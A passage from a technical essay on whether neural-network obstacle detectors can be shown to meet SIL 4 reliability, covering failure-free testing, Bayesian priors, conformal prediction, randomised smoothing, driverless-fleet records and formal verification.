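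In one respect, a frozen network is easier to test than most programs. The formulas assume that the chance of failure does not depend on what the system did earlier. Daniels and Tudor object that most software has a memory. For example, a program with a leap-year bug could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. A frozen network that processes each image separately does not keep track of dates or counts, but the code around it may, and a system that tracks an object from image to image has to store information from earlier images. Designers can deal with this by returning the system to the same starting state after every encounter, as Ladkin notes some nuclear protection systems do.

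### Counting what engineers believed before the test

Ladkin explains 95 per cent confidence as a chance of at least 19 in 20 that the claim is true. Strictly, though, the calculation gives the chance that a system at the limit would pass, which is 1 in 20. Suppose that developers submit 100 detectors, of which one is flawless and 99 are just over the limit. The flawless one passes, and so do about five of the others, so only about one in six of the detectors that pass meets the limit.

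How much a test result should convince an assessor therefore depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Bayesian statistics combines the two, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has that for a new safety system, and a convenient guess can make the answer too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 50 per cent confident that the PFD is no more than 10⁻⁵." The method then uses whichever prior distribution fitting this statement gives the least favourable result.

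Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the PFD is at most ε, and let p be the limit to be shown, which is higher than ε. In the worst case, a good system is only just good, with a PFD of exactly ε, and a bad one is only just bad, with a PFD slightly above p, so that it is as hard as possible to expose. After n demands without failure, the confidence that the PFD is within the limit is at least

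θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and the SIL 4 limit of p = 10⁻⁴, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 10⁻⁵ | Confidence in SIL 4 after 30,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 84,000 |
| 10% | 62% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 8,300 |

Good prior evidence shortens the test, but not by orders of magnitude unless the assessor was nearly convinced already. In continuous mode, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour still needs 8.3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, or about 9,500 years. The assessor also needs some prior confidence in a bound stricter than the limit being claimed. If the assessor is 50 per cent confident that the PFD is at most 10⁻⁴ and can say nothing more, then in the worst case the PFD is either just within the limit or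 just above it. No amount of failure-free testing can distinguish the two, so the confidence stays at 50 per cent.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) apply this method to frozen networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They treat the network's average error rate in its operating domain as its PFD and base the prior confidence on how developers built and checked the network. In one example, a verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same in a small region around each known input. If these regions cover all but a share ε of the possible inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the error rate is at most ε. The assessor then sets θ below 100 per cent to allow for mistakes in the tool and for the possibility that the correct answer changes within a region.

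Their example has inputs along a single line, where small regions can cover most of the length. A camera image has millions of dimensions, and small regions around known images cover almost none of that space. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to turn most development activities into a number, and that expert judgement seems inevitable. That is a serious weakness at SIL 4, because in the table an assessor needs less testing if they are confident in a PFD of 10⁻⁵ before the test begins.

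For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. This gives a more useful prior. With 50 per cent confidence that the program is perfect, 30,000 failure-free demands give just over 95 per cent confidence in SIL 4. One line of code that compares a pressure with a limit might justify that much initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar aim for networks, in which the only remaining errors are on inputs that people disagree on how to label, but a detector on an open railway line is far from achieving this.

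They also count each camera image as a demand. They expect the dependence between successive demands to matter little when failures are rare, but want more research on this. For the train it matters a great deal, because 30,000 images might show only 300 obstacles, and 300 encounters without a miss support a limit of about one miss in 100 encounters.

### Whether the test resembles the railway

All these calculations assume that test inputs occur in the same proportions as inputs in service. A limit that developers compute from calibration data depends on a similar condition. Ladkin insists that the proportions must match exactly. In some programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs differ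 in only one point.

Developers usually test an image network on a held-out set, a batch of images that they did not use in training. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that such sets have little statistical basis because they are not random samples. Developers choose the categories and then gather images from search engines or their own cameras, so an image that is not online or was taken in bad light may have no chance of inclusion. Goldman and Tsotsos take a formula from survey statistics for the mean squared error of the measured accuracy:

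average of ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images that could occur, n is the number in the test, σ² is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test and whether the network gets it right. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. If ρ² averages 0.01, a test set containing half of all possible images is no more informative than 100 randomly chosen images. The test set also gives no way to estimate ρ.

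The example exaggerates the problem. Goldman and Tsotsos quote a bound under which ρ² can average at most n/(N − n) for a small sample. For a billion test images out of 10²⁰, that is about 10⁻¹¹, so a value of 0.01 is impossible. Under this bound, the error can lie anywhere from zero to its largest possible value. Their argument therefore leaves open whether estimates from held-out sets are badly wrong, but it does show that a larger set doesn't provide the guarantee of a better estimate that a SIL 4 claim requires.

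Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some settings provide a random sample. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and, if its X-rays change little from year to year, use them to test a network for that hospital. A railway could similarly record every metre its trains travel on one line. The sample would be representative, but it would contain obstacles only as often as they occur, so collecting 30,000 obstacles on the well-fenced line would again take 3 × 10⁸ hours.

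Testers who stage obstacles have to choose which kinds to include. If they leave out kinds that make up a share q of real encounters, the detector could miss every obstacle of those kinds, so no number of staged successes can support a limit below q. A claim of 10⁻⁴ needs evidence that everything the testers left out makes up less than one encounter in 10,000. Records of past incidents can help, since railways know a good deal about what ends up on their tracks. But even 1,000 such records would probably contain no example of a kind that makes up one encounter in 10,000.

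Even a thorough list can leave out something that nobody thought relevant. Ladkin describes software whose developer had deliberately avoided any use of satellite navigation. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### Keeping the network and its surroundings the same

A test becomes less representative as the line changes. Vegetation grows, the operator replaces the headlights, and a new footpath brings people to a place where there were none. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, on which software from Ariane 4 failed catastrophically in slightly different flight conditions. This problem is worse for a test that lasts decades, because the railway may have changed so much by the end that the first hours of testing no longer represent it.

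The network has to stay the same too. According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability claim applies only to the tested version on the tested hardware, and any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. For conventional software, the justification might be that an edit affects only one function, but retraining a network can change its answer on any image. A developer who retrains every month and runs 3 × 10⁸ new hours each time would need about 400,000 units running day and night.

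Recordings can reduce the amount of new testing each version needs. If the railway stored the camera images from every encounter, engineers could run them through the new network and check that it detects each obstacle in time. Every success would count for the new version as it did for the old. This works for an obstacle detector because it does not affect the camera images until the train brakes. It works less well for a network that steers a car, since a small change in steering alters every later image. The recordings also lose their value as a test if the developers trained the new version on them, because the network may have memorised them.

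### Simulating rare events

A simulator can stage obstacles far faster than people can. Rare-event simulation concentrates the runs on situations in which the network is most likely to fail, so that very small probabilities can be estimated from a manageable number of runs.

One technique, importance sampling, makes rare conditions common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that the detector misses obstacles only in dense fog at dusk, that one real encounter in 10,000 happens in such conditions, and that the detector misses one per cent of the obstacles there. Its overall miss rate is 10⁻⁶, so ordinary sampling would produce about one miss in a million encounters. Engineers can instead set the simulator to produce foggy dusk half the time. Of 10,000 simulated encounters, about 5,000 take place in fog and 50 end in a miss. Fog is 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the line,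 so each miss counts as only 1/5,000:

50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

Another technique, splitting, does not require knowing the dangerous conditions in advance. The simulator runs ordinary encounters and keeps the 10 per cent in which the detector gave the obstacle the lowest scores. It makes small variations of these, keeps the lowest-scoring 10 per cent again, and repeats this until the scores fall below the braking threshold. If that takes six stages, the miss rate is about 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes 6,000 runs and has a standard error of about 23 per cent in the ideal case. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision.

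Both techniques depend on the simulator in three ways. The network has to fail on simulated images in the same situations as on real ones. The assumed frequencies also have to be right. If foggy dusk is ten times as common as the engineers thought, so are the misses that happen in it. Finally, the search has to reach every important kind of failure. If the simulator has no fallen trees, engineers can't use it to find out that the network misses them. Splitting is also harder to use with networks because it follows a gradual decline in the score. If a detector scores every ordinary scene high and one odd-looking tree near zero, there is no gradual decline to follow.

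Goldman and Tsotsos raise a related objection to accelerated testing. Applying extra heat or stress to a hardware part is informative only if engineers understand how the part fails, and nobody understands image networks that well. Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that none remain. Bishop adds that tests based on a specification miss whatever the specification omits. At SIL 4, engineers would therefore have to validate the simulator itself by comparing its results with real encounters.

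### What driverless fleets have accumulated

The largest public record of learned components in a safety role comes from road traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered more than 300 million miles without a human driver by late October 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese report of remarks by Alphabet's chief executive. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 15 million hours, or 5 per cent of the 3 × 10⁸ hours that SIL 4 requires. The total would be 20 million hours at 15 miles an hour, or 10 million at 30. Tesla's robotaxis have covered just over 10 million miles, or about half a million hours at 20 miles an hour, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving.

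Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles through the end of March, and its fleet was adding about 51 million miles, or 2.5 million hours, a quarter. At that pace it would reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in about 28 years. Fifteen million hours without a dangerous failure would support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. The railway equipment in Short's study had run for nearly 50 times as long.

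The fleet has had failures, but its published record counts crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies roughly 185 such crashes, or about 1.4 for every 100,000 hours. This is much better than human driving, but it is hard to compare with a SIL because the count includes crashes that other drivers caused while every part of the Waymo car worked properly. The count also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody and errors by one component that another corrected, although Ladkin's conditions require a record of these masked failures.

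In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", but the incidents behind the ban caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them. A fleet exactly at the SIL 4 limit would average 0.15 dangerous failures in 15 million hours.

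Many versions of the system also drove those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the record. Under the rule that any change restarts the count, most of the 15 million hours would not support a claim for the version now on the road.

Bishop proposes a way to give credit for changes. If a fleet stops after each dangerous failure while engineers attempt a repair, the expected number of failures over its lifetime is at most the number of dangerous faults divided by the probability that a repair succeeds. With one fault and a success probability of 0.1, the limit is ten failures. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.01, however often the fault would cause failures if left unrepaired. Standards do not accept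 this argument, partly because it exposes early users to more risk. It also limits accidents, whereas a SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures. Ten failures would meet the SIL 4 limit only if the fleet ran for at least a billion hours in total. Bishop's example fleet, which grows by ten units a month for five years, cannot reach 30 million hours.

The assumptions about repair are the weakest part for a network. Bishop assumes a small number of separate faults and repairs that add no new ones, but retraining a network doesn't guarantee either. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May 2026 after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July. Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite those changes, according to the California department.

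## Whether a network's own uncertainty can supply the bound

Most image classifiers convert their raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, like probabilities. Training only pushes these numbers towards the right labels on the training images, and does not tie them to how often the network is wrong on a railway line. A score of 0.0001 for "obstacle" therefore need not mean that one such image in 10,000 contains an obstacle. If it did, engineers could read the failure rate from the scores and skip the 30,000 test encounters. Several methods are designed to give a better-founded probability, but they differ in what that probability refers to and how much data they need.

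### Bounds from the training data

A network may have memorised its training images, so its error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on new images. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case by training networks on images of house numbers while penalising them for representing images of the same digit in similar ways. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100 per cent, but accuracy on new images fell towards 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

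A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error rate for new inputs that allows for this effect. In the simplest case, the developer fixes a set of M possible networks in advance, and training picks one of them. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a formula that holds for all M networks at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

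Here n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the conditions the network will meet in service. With M = 100 candidates, n = 1,000 examples, a training error of 26 per cent and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 32.2 per cent. M matters because with more candidates, one is more likely to fit the examples by luck.

Alquier considers a small network with 100 hidden units that takes greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels. Each weight can be only −1 or +1, so there are 2^1,000,100 candidate networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula limits the true error to about 5.9, or 590 per cent. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

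For a network that makes no training errors, the failure-free test formula gives a better bound. A network with an error rate above p makes no errors on n examples with probability below (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that any of M such networks does so is below M(1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this chance below δ takes about ln(M/δ)/p examples. At p = 10⁻⁴, that is the familiar 30,000 for a single network and 7 billion for Alquier's small network.

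Real weights can take far more than two values, so PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of networks with a distance between probability distributions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a distribution P over all possible weights before seeing the data. After training there is a second distribution Q, typically a narrow cloud around the trained weights. One of the central bounds in Alquier's tutorial is

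kl(r | R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

where r is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R is their average true error. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P, and kl is the same measure applied to two error rates. If r is zero, R is at most the right-hand side. A limit of 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 94,000 error-free examples even if training has not moved Q at all, and about ten million if KL(Q‖P) is 1,000.

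In a large network KL(Q‖P) tends to be large, because training changes so many weights. Widening the cloud reduces it, but the networks in the cloud then make more mistakes. When Göring and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights of ResNet-18, a common image network, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, although a simple classifier that used the same network's internal representation still reached 84 per cent. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) identifies a more basic limit, which is that these bounds depend only on how well networks drawn from P perform, and few networks drawn before training perform well. The bound also describes the average network in the cloud, whereas the train carries one particular network.

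Newer methods certify the trained network itself. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the space of inputs into regions and calculate a bound on the error from how the training examples are spread over them. They obtained meaningful bounds for 30 networks trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. For one network with a measured error of 20 per cent, the bound was 30 per cent. With the number of regions they suggest, the gap between the bound and the measured error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so reducing it from 0.1 to 10⁻⁴ would take 10¹² times as much data.

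Göring and colleagues leave out a fifth of the images, train a network on the rest, and classify each left-out image by the labels of the training images that the network represents most similarly. They then sum upper limits on three rates: how often this nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with one trained on all the data. If the representation comes from a network trained on other data, they can certify the nearest-neighbour classifier directly.

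| Images | What the certificate covers | Measured error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, the same in 100 classes | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, pretrained DINOv2 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Nearest neighbours, pretrained DINOv2 | 20.9% | 23.1% |

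Göring and colleagues list bounds from 2022 of about 58 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 95 per cent for CIFAR-100, so bounds for those images have improved a lot since then. On MNIST, a bound from 2021 was already about 2.3 per cent, though it covered a network with random weights. The best figure in the table, 1.4 per cent, is still 140 times the SIL 4 limit for the well-fenced line. Most of it is real error, and no valid bound can be lower than the real error. The last two certificates are close to the measured error because they come from a test on held-out images. By the same formula, a perfect score on 10,000 held-out images would certify an error of 0.14 per cent. A certificate of 10⁻⁴ would require about 170,000 images without a mistake, compared with 30,000 for a direct test.

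Kaindl and Kramer want to use such bounds in the risk analysis. They suggest that developers whose bound is too high should add data, including rare cases, and retrain the network. They acknowledge that adding hand-picked examples can break the assumption that the examples reflect operating conditions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network as it is and replaces its single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual procedure:

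1. Take a trained network and n labelled calibration examples that it has not seen.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the true answer fits the network's output.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, because the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. This requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out, but a poor network produces large sets.

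Engineers should calibrate the train's detector on obstacles alone, not on all images. If one image in 36,000 shows an obstacle, a detector that never reports one is right about 99.997 per cent of the time, which satisfies an α of 10⁻⁴. They should also use one score per encounter, because successive images are not exchangeable with images from other encounters. This could be the highest obstacle score the network gives before it is too late to brake. The train then stops whenever the obstacle score reaches the calibrated threshold.

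If α is less than 1/(n + 1), the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every answer, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes. The guarantee still holds, but only because the train always brakes. An informative set requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples.

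Even that number is not enough for a safety case, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of the actual coverage for one particular set. With 9,999 obstacles and α = 10⁻⁴, the miss rate exceeds 10⁻⁴ with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that this spread is a particular problem in safety-critical uses, where a single predictor has to work. Reducing the 37 per cent to 5 per cent takes as many encounters as a failure-free test:

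| Limit per encounter | Obstacles for an informative answer | Obstacles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99,999,999 | 300 million |

Conformal prediction has one advantage over a failure-free test, which is that a missed obstacle doesn't invalidate it. The miss only lowers the braking threshold until the detector would have caught the obstacle. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, though, and if one fallen tree in the calibration set scores hardly more than empty track, the train will brake for almost anything.

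The guarantee is also an average over inputs. A detector with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ may miss every member of a group that makes up one encounter in 10,000. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate separately only for groups they identify in advance, such as people at night or animals in fog, and each group needs its own 30,000 encounters.

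Pasche and colleagues address the shortage of data by fitting a standard curve from extreme value theory, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the highest calibration scores and extending it beyond the data. In an application to river floods, this gave finite prediction intervals where the usual method gave infinite ones or missed too many floods. To be safe, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold and divide α between the confidence interval and the threshold. At α = 10⁻⁴, the confidence interval may then be wrong only about once in 20,000 times, and checking that would require the data the method was meant to replace. A smooth curve is also more plausible for river levels than for obstacles, because the score for a tree that resembles the embankment need not follow the same curve as the other scores.

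### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for each image separately. A computer makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the network gives the winning answer with probability p, which must be more than one half, the vote cannot change for any image within a distance of

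R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to full brightness or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 levels.

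Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates a lower limit from the copies. That estimate has a probability δ of being wrong, which adds to the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate and δ = 0.001, which by itself is ten times the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand. But if all the copies agree, lowering δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸ takes only 2.7 times as many copies for the same radius.

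Computing time is harder to find. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs in this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per photograph. A vote without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, but 12 per cent of images were left undecided. With 10,000 copies that share fell to 1 per cent. A train that processed ten images a second and braked on every undecided vote would hardly move in either case, because it would brake on average about once a second with 100 copies and once every ten seconds with 10,000.

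Like the Miller–Rabin primality test, smoothing has a strict limit on its chance of error for every input, whatever network it uses. But that limit covers only wrong statements about how the vote would go. If the network takes a fallen tree for part of the embankment in all 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies the answer "clear" with the largest possible radius. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right for 67 per cent of images, and both right and certified to a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent. With stronger noise, it was right and certified to a distance of 3 for 12 per cent. Ordinary changes in the light move an image much further than that. Darkening a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels by 8 of 255 levels moves it a distance of about 12.

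### Bayesian networks and dropout

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The developer starts from a prior distribution, and the training data change it by Bayes' rule:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The result is the posterior distribution. To classify an image, the computer draws several sets of weights from it, runs the network with each and averages the scores. If the sets give different answers, the training data were not enough to settle the answer. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so developers approximate it, for example with a separate bell curve for each weight. Another approximation, which needs less computation, is to leave dropout on in service and measure uncertainty by the spread of the answers over perhaps 50 passes. Engineers can draw the weights or the dropped units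 once, before installation, so that the same image always gives the same result.

A certificate for such a network gives the share of the posterior that satisfies a requirement, for instance that the answer stays "obstacle" under any small change to a given image. One way to compute this share is to draw sets of weights from the posterior and check each with a verification tool. If 30,000 draws all pass, at least 99.99 per cent of the posterior satisfies the requirement, with 95 per cent confidence. Another way is to find ranges of weights within which the requirement provably holds and add up their posterior probability. This becomes difficult in large networks. With a million independent weights, the range within five standard deviations of every mean holds only 56 per cent of the posterior, and a proof has to cover every combination of weights in that range.

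Both calculations give a probability over weights, but a failure rate is a frequency over encounters, so a network can have a well-formed posterior and still fail often. Suppose no training image shows a person in grey clothes at dusk. Nothing in the data then makes the sampled networks differ in their outputs for such a person, and if the prior or the other images lead them all to output "clear", the posterior assigns near certainty to that answer. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of that certainty more precise.

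The same gap appears when a network reports a distance with an error margin. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* applies a formula from an IEC specification for sensors that protect people, under which the measurement must lie within its permitted range with probability

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 4 and one obstacle in 100 hours, P must exceed 1 − 10⁻⁶. The paper's example assumes normally distributed errors, in which case a range of 4.9 standard deviations either side is enough. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, they leave that range about 1,500 times as often as permitted.

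*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) discusses a condition from the economist Dow, who holds that a probability is measurable only if people know both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. Engineers know neither completely on an open railway line, but they can compare the network's probabilities with what happens. A network is calibrated if, for example, 1 per cent of the images to which it gives an obstacle probability of 1 per cent contain an obstacle. Checking a stated probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about three million images with that score, none containing an obstacle. Calibration is also a weak requirement. If one image in 36,000 contains an obstacle, a network that gives every image that probability is perfectly calibrated but can't detect any obstacles.

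### Handing over when unsure

An uncertainty estimate can be useful without being a failure rate. When the network's uncertainty is high, the system can abstain and hand over to a fallback, such as braking the train. Kaindl and Kramer expect classifiers that abstain to help with inputs outside the conditions the network was trained on.

How much abstaining on uncertain cases helps depends on which errors it catches. If the detector misses a share m of obstacles and flags a share u of those cases as uncertain, the system still misses m(1 − u). A detector that misses one obstacle in 100 therefore meets the limit of 10⁻⁴ only if it flags at least 99 per cent of its misses, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ only if it flags at least 99.99 per cent. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, abstaining on 12 per cent of encounters leaves 88 per cent of the misses in place.

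Abstention can make a system much safer, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of misses come with a warning, engineers need to observe about 300 misses, all with warnings. A detector that misses one obstacle in 100 produces 300 misses in 30,000 encounters, which is as many encounters as the direct test requires.

Recent experiments suggest that uncertainty estimates are least reliable when conditions change, which is when the train would depend on them most. *Reaching the Tail* (2026) tested conformal intervals for monthly forecasts with a calibration set fixed at 254 rows. Intervals for the current month contained the true value 81.5 per cent of the time when the set included no months with rare events, and 89.2 per cent when it included 16. For forecasts six months ahead, the figure rose only from 62.7 to 67.8 per cent,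 so about a third of the outcomes still fell outside the intervals.

Göring and colleagues repeated their ImageNet calculation on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. The error of the best classifier in the first test rose from 20.9 to 37.5 per cent, far above its earlier certificate of 23.1 per cent. Part of the rise may be because the new collection had fewer reference images. They needed labelled images from the new collection to compute a valid new certificate, of 43.0 per cent, and a train that meets unfamiliar conditions has no such labels.

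*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate monitor that does not rely on the network's confidence. The monitor records the network's internal activity for past decisions, groups similar cases and draws a box around each group, marked good or bad according to whether the decisions were right. The system accepts a new answer only if the activity falls inside a good box. Bensalem and colleagues would limit the error rate within each box and the chance that a new input is placed in the wrong box, but they leave combining the two limits for future work and report no measurements. If each of 1,000 boxes had to meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ separately, the monitor would need 30 million error-free encounters. The monitor also cannot distinguish between scenes that produce the same internal activity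 in the network. If a fallen tree produces the same activity as an empty embankment, that activity falls inside a good box and the monitor accepts the answer "clear".

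## Proving properties of a trained network

The limits discussed so far come from samples, so their strength depends on how many inputs engineers have collected. Formal verification replaces the sample with a calculation that covers every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many. The question is whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write the property to be proved as

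x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X is the region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. If the property holds, no test will ever find an input in X that breaks the rule. If it does not hold, there is a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a tiny network watches the chemical reactor for the start of a runaway. Its inputs are the temperature x₁ and the rate at which the temperature is rising, x₂. On both scales, 0 is the lower edge of the danger zone and 1 is the top of the measuring range. The network has two hidden units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU (rectified linear unit):

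h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂

The plant shuts down if y is above 0. The property to prove is that y > 0 whenever x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1.

The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. This gives y a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. But y can't actually be that low, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. The method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both units receive the same inputs.

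Splitting the second unit into two cases solves this problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, the unit is active and h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so

y = 0.5 + (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0.5 + 2x₂ ≥ 0.5

If x₁ is less than x₂, the unit is inactive and h₂ is 0, so

y = 0.5 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5

The first unit needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this region. There are no other cases, so y is always at least 0.5 and the property holds. If the trained constant were −0.2 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would lead to a counterexample at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where y is −0.2 and the plant keeps running.

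Each unit that can be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How tools avoid checking every case

One family of methods treats verification as constraint solving. The solver takes the network's equations, adds the forbidden result (here y ≤ 0) and looks for values that satisfy them all. If there are none, the property holds. Weighted sums are easy to solve, but each ReLU adds two cases to consider, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of combinations quickly grows exponentially. The solver Reluplex handles the sums first and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it can often leave many of them unsplit.

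Abstract interpretation instead pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer, using a simple shape that is sure to contain every real output. The interval calculation above is the crudest version. A better one encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, and applying this to h₂ gives

y ≥ 0.5 + (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 ≥ 0

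This raises the lower limit from −0.5 to 0, which is still just short of a proof that y > 0.

Branch and bound combines the two approaches by computing quick bounds like these and splitting a unit, or the input region, only where the bounds are too loose. The most successful current tools work this way and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

A verification method is sound if every property it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since their failure in the example did not mean that the network was unsafe. A program that only searches for counterexamples can disprove a property but never prove it. Splitting makes a method complete for ReLU networks, but the time it needs can grow exponentially. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability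 of Safety Nets*, cite a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance that found none both complete and able to handle large problems.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

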